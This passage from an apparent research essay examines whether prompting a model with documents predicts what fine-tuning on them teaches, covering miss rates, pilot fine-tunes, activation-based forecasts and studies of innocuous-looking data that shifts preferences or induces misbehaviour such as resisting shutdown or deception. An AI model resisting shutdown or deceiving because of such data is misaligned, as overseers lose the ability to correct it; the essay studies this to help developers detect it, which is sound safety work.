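Some cases fit only loosely. On syllogisms, both methods beat guessing, but prompting did much better. The nonsense comparisons are closer to a false alarm, because prompting did better there too, though by a smaller margin. With Voldemort, the prompted model gave the right name but showed little of the harmful behaviour that appeared after fine-tuning. A developer who checked only the name would have predicted the persona correctly but badly underestimated how harmfully the fine-tuned model would behave.

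The format of the prompt can also change which row a case belongs in. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, harmful answers had almost no effect on Gemini when the prompt presented them as documents, which is how a developer would naturally paste in training data.

### What a failed prompt shows

A model may fail to infer a hidden variable from documents in its prompt because the documents lack the evidence or because the model didn't use it. Only the first explanation gives assurance that training on the same documents won't teach the model the variable, and the failure alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

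When all the documents fit in the prompt, Chlon and Huang's bound limits fine-tuning's advantage over prompting to the prompted model's decoding loss. If that loss were known to be small, a failed prompt would be reassuring, because training could extract little more. But measuring the loss requires knowing how well an ideal reader would do. Solving the equations gives the answer for parities, though nobody knows how to calculate it for a collection of laboratory protocols.

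Even a proof that the documents contain no evidence wouldn't rule out every effect of training, because the bound limits how well a model can predict correct answers but doesn't limit how much worse it can become. For example, a model that says the United States has 38 states after training on old bird names has become worse at answering the question, without extracting a fact from its data.

A failed prompt still provides some evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Let m be the miss rate, the probability that the prompt fails when training would teach the fact. Let s be the probability that the prompt fails when training wouldn't teach it. Then

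odds after failure = odds before × m / s.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that training will teach the fact, with m = 0.5 and s = 0.9. After a failed prompt, the chance falls to about 6%, or to about 8.5% if m is 0.75. These figures are invented, but they show that a test that misses half of the dangers changes the estimate little, even if it rarely gives a false alarm.

### What a successful prompt shows

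If the model answers correctly with the documents in the prompt and fails without them, the documents contain enough evidence and this model can use it. With the same invented figures and m at 0.5, a successful prompt test raises the estimated chance that training will teach the fact from 10% to about 36%. Success therefore changes the estimate more than failure does, though in this example training still probably wouldn't teach the fact.

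The celebrity reversals show that training may not teach a fact even when prompting succeeds, so a developer who removed documents whenever a prompt test succeeded would lose some useful data for no benefit.

That drawback may be acceptable if the fact is dangerous enough. A successful prompt also reveals a risk that doesn't depend on training, because a user who has the same documents can give them to a model and ask the same question. Removing the documents from the training data won't prevent this if they are public.

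### Why the cases don't give error rates

Counting the cases in the table doesn't give a reliable estimate of m, the miss rate. For example, prompting reproduced the effect of the Hitler facts but missed those of the bird names, the German city names and the Israeli dishes, a miss rate of three in four. Even if those four datasets were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for m would run from about 19% to 99%.

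The cases weren't randomly sampled, so the number in each column mostly reflects what researchers were looking for. Researchers published the bird-name result because the fine-tuning had a surprising effect. Treutlein and colleagues chose their tasks to show that fine-tuning could succeed, and other researchers studied reversals because fine-tuning was known to fail at them. Several cases also come from GPT-3.5, so a weakness in that model at reading long prompts could explain most of the cases where a prompt test failed to predict that fine-tuning would teach a hidden value.

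In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automated the search for ordinary-looking training data that changes a model's behaviour in unexpected ways, such as making it resist being shut down. They found 6,575 such datasets for eight kinds of behaviour. Testing each one in a prompt would measure the miss rate much better than four examples can. But every dataset in the collection has an effect, so it couldn't show how often prompting gives false alarms. The search also favoured datasets whose effects language models had failed to predict, so the measured miss rate would probably be higher than the rate for ordinary data.

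Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide a more balanced set of cases in *Alignment Forecasting*. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets, some deliberately flawed and some benign, and recorded whether each of 16 kinds of misbehaviour increased. Only about 22% of the cases in their test set showed an increase, so these data could be used to measure both kinds of error in a prompt test. The results would apply to misbehaviour, though, not to facts that a model infers.

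### Ways to improve the test

Letting the prompted model reason in writing (chain of thought) could catch cases like parities, where the documents determine the answer but finding it takes several steps. The test would then measure whether a model can find the answer at all, rather than what it can infer in one pass. That suits a cautious developer, since it is closer to testing whether the documents contain the fact. It also takes more computation and produces more false alarms, because a model may reason its way to conclusions that training would never teach it. Chain of thought probably wouldn't help with the bird names, since reasoning about nineteenth-century ornithology doesn't lead to the conclusion that a model should talk as if the telegraph were new. In a different test, a model that reasons about how training works might predict this effect.

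Adding examples to a prompt helps when the evidence is weak. Telling a coin with a bias of 0.7 from one with a bias of 0.8, for instance, takes 122 flips. In several experiments, however, prompted models stopped improving long before the context window was full. A prompt also can't hold a pretraining corpus. A window of one million tokens would hold 1/500,000 of the 500 billion tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used in the main stage of pretraining. Their keyword list flagged 8% of the documents, but even those would come to about 40 billion tokens if they were of average length. Someone therefore has to choose which documents to test, which requires suspecting what facts they might reveal. In the 2024 experiment, the researchers knew the hidden values and could select the relevant documents.

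GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 with the same prompts about cities, so running the prompt test on a stronger model would produce some correct warnings that a weaker model would miss. But a stronger model is also more likely to know the dangerous fact already, which makes its answer harder to interpret.

A strong model could also predict what training will do, but more information about the run doesn't always improve its predictions. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) gave language models the start of a fine-tuning run and had them predict how its loss would develop. Claude Opus 5 became less accurate when given full details of the run, because it overestimated how much memorisation would result from several passes through the data. In one run, the loss fell from 0.625 to 0.526. Claude predicted 0.535 from the curve alone and 0.210 with the extra details. GPT-5.6 Sol adjusted its predictions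 less and became slightly more accurate. These were predictions of training loss, which is easier to define than what a model will learn.

A pilot fine-tune of a smaller model on the suspect documents tests the right process, since it changes weights. It could catch effects that a prompt misses, like the bird names. Ye and colleagues searched for their datasets using a model with 1.7 billion parameters, usually with about 150 examples per dataset. Many of the effects also appeared in larger models and other model families, which is encouraging for using small pilots to predict changes in behaviour.

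A small pilot might not reveal whether a larger model can infer a hidden fact. Fine-tuned GPT-4 answered questions about the hidden values better than GPT-3.5 even on tasks where it predicted the training data no better, so a small model could fit the documents and still fail to infer the hidden fact. The training method matters too. Fine-tuned Gemma could name a hidden city only with an adapter on one of a few particular layers, so a pilot that put the adapter on a different layer would have missed the danger that the model could infer the city.

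A pilot also needs a control, such as the same training on similar documents without the suspect evidence. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on false documents to suppress biological knowledge, but this often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect the documents made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the test. Without a control, a developer could mistake such a rise for inference from hidden evidence.

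**Questioning the trained model** catches things no forecast anticipated, but only after the developer has paid for the training run and the model exists. It also depends on asking good questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option would score 46% on a four-option biology test, so they removed questions other models could answer from the options alone. They also put worked examples in the prompt and retrained the models on the forbidden subject to see whether the knowledge was only hidden.

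A developer who doesn't know what to look for can compare the model before and after training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), an AI agent forms hypotheses about what a model was fine-tuned on, then tests them with questions that the original and fine-tuned versions should answer differently. This works best when the training has a narrow subject. A fact inferred from a few documents in a huge corpus would probably leave a much weaker trace.

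### Forecasting the effects of fine-tuning from the data

Some researchers have tried to predict the effects of training without first observing them in a prompted model. Chen and colleagues gave language models 100 examples from a dataset and asked for the probability that training on it would increase a particular kind of misbehaviour, such as deception. Leading models did little better than guessing, with AUCs between 0.48 and 0.65. When the models that were going to be trained forecast their own changes, the AUC was 0.448. These models were also weaker than the other forecasters, so the result doesn't show that models are especially bad at predicting changes in themselves.

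A more structured method reached an AUC of 0.80. A language model inspected each dataset and rated how coherently it encouraged each kind of misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combined this rating with three other numbers: the dataset's highest rating for any misbehaviour, how often the behaviour in question had emerged in earlier training runs, and how often the target model already showed it. The highest rating contributed most to the forecasts, so the best warning sign was data that strongly encouraged some kind of misbehaviour, even if it wasn't the kind being forecast.

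The probabilities improved less than the ranking. Their average squared error was 0.134, where 0 is perfect. Always forecasting 22%, roughly the share of cases that showed an increase, would score about 0.17. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four numbers, ranked the cases almost as well as the statistical model, but its squared error was 0.206, worse than the constant forecast. A developer could use its forecasts to decide which datasets to check first but shouldn't take the probabilities literally.

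The structured method also did better than a forecaster that could see how weaker models had behaved after training on the same data, so pilot runs on weak models are not necessarily the best guide. Models trained on ordinary chat data filtered with the forecasts usually gave fewer misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions than models trained on unfiltered data. In longer simulated conversations, the advantage was too small to establish.

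People also find these effects hard to predict. In a test on 64 of the datasets from Ye and colleagues, machine-learning researchers identified an effect in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A leading language model scored 86%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the poor forecasts in the other study, because Chen and colleagues asked whether there would be an effect at all, whereas all 64 datasets in this test had one.

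A third approach is halfway between prompting and training. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, run each training example through the unchanged model and average the activations at its last token. Call this average h. They then ask the model a question and add a multiple of h to its activations:

new activations = original activations + α × h.

Averaging over examples tends to cancel what is peculiar to each one and keep what they share. Small changes in the same direction can accumulate in a similar way during fine-tuning, so the method might detect patterns too faint for a model to notice in a prompt. The researchers tested it on data that looked harmless but changed a model's favourite animal, leader or place after training. Neither a keyword search nor asking GPT-4o to read the data found anything. For Qwen3-14B, the percentages of answers naming each favourite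 were as follows.

| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The Reagan forecast had the right direction but missed most of the change, and the New York forecast had the wrong direction. The preference for New York fell sharply, but training on ordinary data also reduced it, to 0.8%, so the fall probably came from fine-tuning in general. Compared with that control, training on the biased data slightly raised the preference, as the method predicted.

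A more basic problem with treating these figures as forecasts is that the researchers tried a range of values for α and reported the best result. A developer wouldn't know the best value in advance, and in the Reagan test, values only slightly too large made the model produce nonsense. The method took about 10% to 27% of the computing time of fine-tuning, but fine-tuning Qwen3-14B took less than an hour on one processor. Running the fine-tune would be easier for a model of that size, and the time saved would matter more for much larger models.

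*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on those questions afterwards. This could help a developer choose which questions to ask, but the method starts from the questions, so it can't identify a dangerous dataset by itself.

### Are the 2024 tasks too simple?

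These results may not apply to pathogens. The model had already been trained on text about Paris, so it only had to link City 50337 to a familiar place. A laboratory step that the developer has removed from the corpus may not correspond to any concept the model has learned. Functions such as x + 883 are closer to something new, but they still combine a familiar operation with a number. The training files also contained thousands of similarly formatted documents on a single kind of problem, whereas hints in a real corpus would be rare and surrounded by irrelevant text.

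Treutlein and colleagues largely concede this in *Connecting the Dots*, but add that the greater variety of pretraining data might also help models make such inferences.

Their concession was about the models of 2024, and GPT-4 had already done better than GPT-3.5 on the same data. Two models aren't enough to establish a trend, especially since OpenAI may have trained them differently. If the parity and city tasks are too simple to show that training will reveal a dangerous fact, they also can't show how often a prompt test would miss one. A current model with a long context window and time to reason might do much better on real documents than GPT-3.5 did on equations.

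The models that O'Brien and colleagues released would allow a more realistic test. Researchers could choose a harmless fact that the filter removed, collect documents that imply it without stating it, and give them to a filtered model both in a prompt and through fine-tuning. The filtered model shouldn't already know the fact, which avoids the main difficulty with using an ordinary model. The model might be too weak to make the inference either way, and the experiment would then need a larger model trained on filtered data.
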